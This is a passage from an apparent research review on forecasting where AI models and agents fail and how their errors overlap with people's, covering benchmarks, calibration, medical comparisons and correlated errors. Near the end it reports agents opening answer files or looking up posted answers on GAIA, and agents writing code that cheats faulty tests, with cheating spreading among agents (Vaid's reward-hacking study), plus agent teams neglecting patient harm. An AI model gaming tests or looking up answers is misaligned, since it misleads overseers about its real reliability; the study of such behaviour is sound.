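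These results contradict the claim that errors are evenly scattered, but they are of limited use for avoiding errors. Someone who never gave GPT-4o a problem from its one weak spot would still encounter almost 89% of its errors. This is partly because a more accurate model has fewer skills on which it fails a third of the time. A lower threshold would reveal more weak spots, but the user would then have to avoid many problems the model usually gets right.

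### Predicting failure from a task's demands

Subject labels are a crude guide to where a model will fail because two questions on the same subject may require very different things. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. Those failures would look random to someone who knew only the label.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to describe these demands precisely enough to predict failures. Several of them had also worked on the 2024 study of easy and hard questions. Most of their 18 scales rate how much of a skill or type of knowledge a question requires, from 0 for none to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone has secretly moved might score 4 for understanding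 other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Two of the scales cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. One rates how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised the answers to common ones. The other rates how much work the question involves. If a model gets 98% of simple sums right, it will get all ten in a set right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

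A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all the scales and on how hard each answer would be to guess. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and, for each model, trained a statistical predictor on the ratings and that model's successes and failures. The predictor could estimate the model's chance of success on a new question from the question's ratings alone.

Suppose a model can handle reasoning at level 4 but chemistry knowledge only at level 2. It will probably fail a question that needs level 1 reasoning and level 4 chemistry knowledge, even though a chemist would find the question easy. The failure would surprise someone who had watched the model solve difficult logic problems, but the predictor would have forecast it.

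Zhou and colleagues tested the predictors on tasks they had left out of the training, and then on whole benchmarks they had left out. They compared them with two methods that use the text of the question instead of the ratings. These are the average AUROCs:

| Basis of the prediction | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained to predict success from the text | 0.79 | 0.69 |
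| Numerical summary of the text's meaning | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Predicting from average accuracy does no better than guessing, because it gives every question the same chance of success. The ratings did only slightly better than the trained language model on new tasks. Their advantage was larger on new benchmarks, which are closer to what an employer faces when it gives a model unfamiliar work.

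These AUROCs are similar to the 0.79 for predicting human blunders in chess, but they depend on the mix of questions. The questions ranged from very easy to extremely hard, which makes them easier to rank by likelihood of failure than a set of similar insurance claims. An employer whose tasks make similar demands can expect a lower AUROC.

Microsoft's article reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed, but always predicting success for GPT-4o would have been right about 71% of the time.

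The method also worked less well on new benchmarks for some of the strongest models. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.81 on new tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that few of the questions were hard enough for the best models to get wrong. Models have improved a lot since then, so researchers will have to keep adding harder questions to collect enough failures to train the predictors.

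### Predicting a score from a description

A company may want to know roughly how well a model will do before anyone has built a test. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast scores from written descriptions of benchmarks. They collected 2,290 published results, all for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and removed the benchmarks' names and any scores from the descriptions.

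GPT-5's forecasts were off by an average of about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Always forecasting the overall average would have been off by 21 to 23 points. If the true score was 70, a typical GPT-5 forecast would be 55 or 85, an error that could change whether someone uses a model. The error was almost the same for results published after GPT-5's training data ended, so it was not simply repeating scores from that data. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder.

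Seven doctoral students specialising in language technology and machine learning also made 20 forecasts each. Their average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 points from ignoring the description and giving the average every time. Seven people are too few to show how well experts in general can forecast.

Even a correct forecast of 80% would not show a company which fifth of the work to check.

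### An agent's confidence in its own work

A company could decide what to check by asking an AI agent how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues' predictability scores measure how well this works. After an agent finished a task, they showed it the full record of its work and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They chose this method because ordinary customers can't access the internals of the leading commercial models.

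The scores therefore don't measure how well an outsider could predict the failures. The insurer whose system makes all its errors on foreign-currency claims can predict where it will fail, but if the system reports 90% confidence on every claim, its AUROC is only 0.5. Conversely, an agent can report doubt about a task that nobody else expected to cause trouble.

The agent also rates its confidence after it has acted. If it refunds the wrong amount, it may report low confidence, and a supervisor can then review the case, but the money has already gone. To decide beforehand which tasks to keep from the agent, the company needs a forecast based on the task.

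The agents' calibration scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.93, averaged over the two benchmarks. The score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success, so the worst agent was off by 64 percentage points on average and the best by 7. AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. Even the agent with the highest AUROC would rate a random success above a random failure only about three times in four.

Newer models have done better on the airline tasks, as three of Princeton's results pages show:

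| Model | Released | Calibration score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Claude 3 Haiku's confidence tended to be higher when the agent had failed. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of their earlier results for 14 models, reports that on one benchmark most models distinguished their successes from their failures no better than chance. GPT-5.5 has clearly improved on that. But the figures are imprecise, because 26 tasks attempted five times each make only 130 attempts. An agent that succeeds on 80% of them has just 26 failures to detect, many of which will be repeats on the same few tasks.

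On GAIA, newer models were no better at picking out their own failures, and some were worse. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent solved 79.2% of the tasks but had the lowest AUROC, at 0.57. Another agent solved only 33.2% but had one of the highest AUROCs, at 0.80.

Some of the improvement in calibration may come simply from higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is off by 60 points if it succeeds 30% of the time, but by only 10 if it succeeds 80% of the time. Its calibration improves even though it is no better at identifying which tasks it will fail. In the Princeton results, the three least accurate agents also had the three worst calibration scores.

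Schneier and Sanders's claim that models are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right is too strong for many recent agents. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to underestimate its success on GAIA. An agent's low confidence gives some warning of failure, but the warning is too weak for a company to check only low-confidence cases.

### Different results on the same task

Some failures are impossible to predict from the task because an agent may complete it on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues used settings meant to minimise this variation where they could, and ran every task five times. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. This is essentially the index O'Connor used for agreement between accident coders. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds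 on four.

The agents' average consistency scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. This means two attempts at the same task had a 72% chance of producing the same result for the least consistent agent and a 92% chance for the most consistent. Figures from the first version of the research, published in February 2026, are too low because the formula mistakenly scored every task with mixed results as zero.

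When Ulery and colleagues retested fingerprint examiners, the examiners repeated 86% to 90% of their decisions. This measure is not equivalent to the one used for the agents, because examiners chose between several conclusions while the agents either passed or failed. But the results suggest that human decisions also show some unexplained variation.

High consistency can come from repeated failure. The least accurate agent, which completed 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.80 on consistency because it failed most tasks every time. A person could easily predict its failures but would have little reason to use it.

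Unpredictable failures would matter less if they were rare. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think agents working alone in high-stakes jobs would need to succeed on 99.9% to 99.999% of tasks before users could stop worrying about which tasks the agents will fail. The most accurate agent in the Princeton results averaged 80%, on tasks that researchers had chosen partly because they are difficult for agents.

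### Teaching people a model's weak spots

A list of an AI's weak spots helps users only if they can tell when one applies. In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 tended to fail and then had them answer multiple-choice questions with its help. The teaching did not make their answers more accurate.

Stringham and colleagues suspected that this was the wrong test, because someone may correctly expect a model to get a statistics question wrong without knowing the answer. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them the earlier study's descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was a large 0.88 standard deviations.

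The result varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous facts about the world | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Secondary-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People did worse on four subjects, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. Accident coders had a similar problem with the 147 codes of the expanded HFACS. Even someone who has learned the categories perfectly can misclassify a case.

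The study was also small and had no comparison group. Its participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because the researchers had found that many people they recruited online misunderstood the task or didn't take it seriously. Everyone saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. But the gains were larger among participants without graduate training in computer science, which suggests ordinary users might benefit at least as much.

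Someone also has to find a model's weak spots before teaching people about them. Stringham and colleagues tested automatic methods for doing this on weak spots they already knew about, and had a language model score how well each description matched, from 1 to 5. Showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored close to 4 in the best cases. The method used to write the descriptions in the 2023 study never scored above 3.25, so the participants in that study may have been taught poor descriptions.

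Most users get no lessons and learn by watching what a model does. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool making ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and won 50 cents each time it succeeded.

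Those who had seen the tool make one error in ten tries bid an average of 27 cents, and those who had seen five errors bid 21 cents. If they bid exactly what the chance was worth, the first group put the tool's probability of success at 54% and the second at 42%. The second group's estimate was only 12 points lower, although the success rate it had seen was 40 points lower. Both groups may also have doubted their own ability, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

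Bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, because a person who can draw a complex diagram can normally draw a simple one. One explanation Anthis and colleagues offer is that the two patterns of error were equally easy to notice. They point out that people have no trouble predicting what a calculator can do, although, unlike a person, it is superb at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. An AI system with strange failures may be just as manageable once its users have learned where it fails.

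### How long a map of one model lasts

Users may have little time to learn a model's weak spots before a newer model appears. GPT-5.5 appeared less than five months after GPT-5.2. Weak spots can also change between models: GPT-3.5 had five in school maths, while GPT-4o had one. A teacher who had trained her colleagues to avoid all five would have had to retrain them for GPT-4o, and until she did, they might have avoided using it on topics where it could help.

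METR's time horizon estimates go out of date quickly. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon becomes almost 11 hours in two years. A manager still using the old figure would badly misjudge which jobs to hand over, but would still be right that longer tasks fail more often.

Retesting a model is much easier than retesting a person. Someone who spent two minutes on each of Zhou and colleagues' 16,108 questions would need about 537 hours, or more than 13 working weeks, and would get tired and learn from the questions. Researchers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, change one word in every question and run them all again. Nuclear safety analysts can't get nearly that many trials from crews.

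More trials don't guarantee a better map of a model's failures, because the model may have access to the answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents in their GAIA set-up could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some had gone straight to websites where the answers were posted. They blocked these routes and published revised results. An agent that looks up an answer appears reliable at a task it might fail in real work, where there is no answer to look up.

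Repeated testing also shows only how an agent handles the cases someone thought to include. An airline can test an agent on the same 26 requests a million times and learn almost nothing about what it will do when a storm cancels every flight and customers ask for things no test covered.

Zhou and colleagues' ratings describe the questions rather than the models, so a company that has rated its own tasks can reuse those ratings for a new model. It still has to measure the new model's abilities by running it on a large set of questions, then train a new predictor, but both steps are automatic. Zhou and colleagues also found that a smaller selection of questions gave consistent ability scores.

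Companies can make such checks only if they know the model has changed. A hospital that replaces a nurse keeps the rest of the ward's staff, and the new nurse is likely to share many of the old one's weaknesses, such as slips with familiar drugs. But when a supplier replaces a model, every copy a company uses may change on the same day. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating reliability tests at intervals, even when nobody has reported a problem.

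## Human and AI errors on the same tasks

Knowing where people make mistakes could help an employer anticipate an AI system's errors, but only if people and the system tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Error rates from separate studies can't show whether they do. If a model answers 80% of exam questions correctly and a doctor diagnoses 80% of her patients correctly, the two have not been tested on the same cases. Researchers have to give both the same cases and compare their answers one by one.

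### Error consistency

Two decision-makers who are usually right will agree on most cases even if their errors are unrelated. To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a standard measure of agreement into one they call error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two decision-makers agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often that would happen by chance, given their accuracies.

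Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and an AI system reads 90 correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both should be right on 72 scans (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong on two (0.2 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 scans, both are wrong on five scans instead of the expected two, and the error consistency is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A score of 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases.

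The radiologist and the AI could never score 1, because the radiologist makes twice as many errors. Even if the AI erred only on scans that the radiologist also got wrong, they would agree on 90 scans and score 0.62. For this reason, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, advise reading the score alongside the two accuracies. They also show that even with 400 cases, the score's margin of uncertainty can span about 0.2.

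When two decision-makers are equally accurate, Klein and colleagues show that the score has a simple meaning. It equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while deciding the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. This makes it possible to work out what a second opinion is worth. Suppose a worker makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a checker who is also right 90% of the time judges the same cases:

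| Error consistency | Worker's errors that the checker also gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 100 |
| 0.3 | 37 of 100 |
| 0.7 | 73 of 100 |
| 1 | 100 of 100 |

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, pairs of people scored 0.33 on average. A person and a network scored about 0.07, while two networks with quite different designs scored 0.71. Knowing which of these pictures people got wrong would therefore have been almost no help in predicting which ones a network would get wrong.

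Those networks are now old. *LAION-C* (2025) reports scores of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer vision models, but it used different images, so the figures are not directly comparable. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier results, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models could have been due to chance.

### Doctors and AI on the same patients

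In medicine, the overlap between human and AI errors varies widely from study to study. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026), Lewis, Wells and colleagues gave the same 30 mammograms to an AI system and 35 readers, most of them radiologists. All showed calcium deposits, and ten showed cancer. In six cases, most of the readers were wrong. The AI was wrong in seven, but only one case was in both groups. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1.4 cases (6 × 7 / 30), so the error consistency is slightly below zero.

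With only 30 cases, this result could easily have come out differently. The researchers also set the AI's threshold for reporting cancer at the score that worked best on these same cases. They note that in their earlier research, the same cases were sometimes difficult for both AI systems and human readers.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, found a moderate overlap between physicians' and language models' errors. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave their five most likely diagnoses for 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed online. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. The cases a model missed were therefore harder than usual for physicians too, although a physician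 could still make up for about a third of the model's failures. These figures imply an error consistency of roughly 0.3.

Those models are also old, and a more accurate model may fail only where people fail too. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with physicians on 40 cases. A majority of the senior physicians were right in 23 cases, while the model was right in 36. The model's four errors were all among the 17 cases that most of the senior physicians got wrong, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

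The senior physicians struggled with all four cases that the model got wrong, so the overlap was complete. The error consistency is only 0.26, which on its own suggests slight overlap, but this is the highest score possible when accuracies are so far apart. A hospital that distrusted the model wherever its senior physicians struggled would have caught all four failures, but would also have flagged 13 cases that the model got right.

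AI may also be more likely to make errors on cases where professionals disagree. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* reports on a system that looks for neck fractures on CT scans. The first two radiologists disagreed on 25 of about 325 scans. The AI was wrong on ten of those 25 (40%), but on only 19 of the others (about 6%). A hospital that rechecked the AI's answer whenever two radiologists disagreed would recheck 8% of the scans and catch about a third of the AI's errors. However, a hospital that already pays two radiologists to read every scan has less need for the AI.

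Other systems make errors that few professionals would make. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* compared a tool with seven radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. On 86 occasions, at least five of the radiologists disagreed with the tool, and they were right on 76 of those occasions. In most of those 76, the tool had missed a fracture that most of the radiologists saw.

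Errors can also differ in direction. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, radiologists made eight errors in judging how far tumours had spread, and seven of these overstated the spread. The paper attributes this to caution in unclear cases. The AI made nine errors, of which four overstated the spread and five understated it. A surgeon who has learned to allow for radiologists' caution would make some of the AI's errors worse by applying the same correction. Still, the radiologists and the AI agreed in 35 of 46 cases, and they were right in 33 of those.

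### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

People and models can fail on different cases and still make the same kinds of mistake. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied this with abstract puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the rest blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

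For each puzzle, the researchers had a short program that carried out the correct rule. They gave a language model the program and a wrong answer from a person or an AI model, and asked it to edit a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They then ran the edited program to check. The edited programs reproduced 49.1% of the human errors studied, and between 51.5% and 62.8% of the errors made by AI models.

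The edited programs suggest that people and models make similar errors and that both tend to oversimplify. On the main set of puzzles, programs that reproduced human errors were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method itself tends to shorten programs, but only by about 5% when the researchers applied it to correct answers. Programs for the models' errors were also shorter than this baseline, especially for the less accurate models. The most common error for both people and models was basing the answer on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it was. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method reproduced, and for 43% to 64% of those made by the models.

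LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from an edited program whether a person or a model had made the error. Their AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. For models that were more accurate than people, the AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than chance. These results may make human and model errors look more similar than they are, because the classifiers had only crude information about which operations each program had gained or lost. The comparison covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model had made at least one error.

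Yet people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates on the puzzles correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four models were GPT-OSS-120B set to reason for different lengths of time, which makes their agreement less impressive but doesn't account for the low correlation with people. Someone with a good list of the mistakes people make on these puzzles could have foreseen many of the models' mistakes, but not which puzzles the models would fail.

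The method also explains errors only after they happen, since it starts from the wrong answer. Often more than one edited program reproduces the same answer, so the method doesn't establish what the solver was thinking. The researchers removed answers that were only one or two squares from correct, because many were probably misclicks. The results therefore cover mistaken rules but not slips, which are common in professional work.

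The human solvers were online volunteers, not professionals at work, and a grid puzzle has little in common with a drug round. The study also tested only two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The most capable models now solve nearly all puzzles of this kind, so their few remaining errors could follow a different pattern.

### Scientists' ratings of which questions are hard

Even when people and models fail on different cases, a professional might be able to judge which questions a model will get wrong. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on this in *SciPredict*, which tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments. They wrote 405 questions, each describing an experiment from a study in physics, chemistry or biology and asking what the researchers had found. The studies were published after March 2025, too recently for the models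 to have learned the results in training.

The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and specialists in the relevant fields got about 20%. Both groups also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Specialists were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% on those they gave the highest. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The models' ratings of their own confidence and of each question's difficulty predicted their accuracy no better.

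Sehwag and colleagues also sorted the models' answers by the specialists' ratings instead of the models' own. The models were more accurate on questions the specialists considered feasible to predict than on those they considered difficult. A laboratory could therefore use a scientist's judgement of a question to decide how far to trust a model's answer, even though the scientist is no more accurate than the model overall.

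This result seems to conflict with the grid puzzle results, where human difficulty was only a weak guide to where models failed. The type of question may explain the difference. A grid puzzle contains everything the solver needs, so failure depends on how the solver reasons. The outcomes of many experiments can't be predicted from a description, and someone who recognises such an experiment has reason to expect both people and models to fail.

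Specialists can't have given the top rating often. If they were right on 80% of the questions where they gave it and at least 5% of the rest, their overall accuracy of 20% means they gave it on no more than about a fifth of the questions. Sehwag and colleagues also turned off web search, which scientists would normally allow, and tested models from 2025 or earlier. On the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, newer models were noticeably better at judging their own work.

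### Errors shared by colleagues and by models

A second opinion is useful only if the second person doesn't repeat the first one's error. Professionals with the same training do make some of the same errors. In Lewis and colleagues' study, the average reader recognised 63% of the cancers and 68% of the healthy cases. Most of the 35 readers were wrong on six of the 30 cases. If every case had been equally hard and the readers' errors unrelated, the expected number of such cases would have been less than one.

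But professionals rarely all share the same error. No two of Ulery and colleagues' fingerprint examiners, for instance, made the same false match.

Asking a second copy of the same AI model is more like asking the same person again than asking a colleague. Extra copies may correct some errors that happen by chance, but they can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

Models from different suppliers also share many errors, so a company may not avoid this problem by using several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did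 accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, models will share a larger proportion of their errors as they become more accurate.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered 98.4% of them correctly, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer.

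Researchers can express this overlap as the number of independent opinions that a panel is worth:

independent votes = number of models / [1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation of their errors]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

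On this task and two similar ones, the panel of models was worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while Kohli's estimates for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison favours people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so the annotators could never all be wrong together. They were also not colleagues with years of shared training. The comparison is still the most direct evidence that a group of people makes more varied errors than a group of models.

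Rewording the prompt adds even less variety to the errors than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) built 21 automated judges of online product data by combining models and prompts. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any single judge.

Zöller and colleagues also found that their five models combined were more likely to include the correct diagnosis in their top five than any single model, though no better than the best single model at ranking it first. Adding a physician improved the results further. Adding a good model to a group of physicians usually improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did, because the model's errors were less like the physicians' errors.

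That advantage may shrink if all the professionals use the same AI system. In the study of children with brittle bones, the radiologists' agreement on each examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the tool. Some of this increase may have come from more of them being right. But if they all defer to the tool when it misses a fracture, a second radiologist will no longer catch the error.

Shared errors are easier to anticipate in one respect, because a test that reveals a weak spot in one copy of a model reveals it in every copy. Testing one radiologist shows much less about other radiologists.

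### Group failures in teams of AI agents

People in groups sometimes fail in ways they would avoid alone. Psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility since the 1960s, when experiments showed that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others could. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents have the same weakness.

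In one task, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's.

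Agents in teams behaved much like bystanders. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and those that noticed it would harm patients were less likely to fix it. Across five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The gap shrank to 4 points among runs in which agents had been equally likely to test the program, notice harm and try to fix it.

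Some remedies that work for people also worked for the agents. The most reliable was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A manager relying on experience with human teams might well have tried peer review first.

Someone relying on experience with people would also have predicted the size of the problem poorly. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps much less clearly on this task than on the first. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

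Research on social norms has found that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so, and deliberate rule-breaking can spread among AI agents too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments. Agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which only code written to cheat could pass. They were told not to cheat and could report the fault instead. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

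Vaid correctly expected that approval would matter to agents, as it does to people. Agents copied a cheat much more often when the record marked it "accepted" than when it was marked "rejected" or had no label. But in one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results still cheated. One reason may be that the record also showed them working code for passing a test that honest code always failed. The agents may have learned mainly how to cheat from this record, whereas a person who sees a colleague punished for a shortcut learns that it is forbidden.

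Neither study gave people the tasks it gave the models, so the comparison with human groups relies on research done in very different settings. The models also differed more than a general theory of groups would suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted, while most agents based on several OpenAI models cheated in the same situation.

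Whether cheating spread also depended on the problem. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first programming problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Research on human norms gave good reason to expect that cheating could spread, but no way to predict on which problem.
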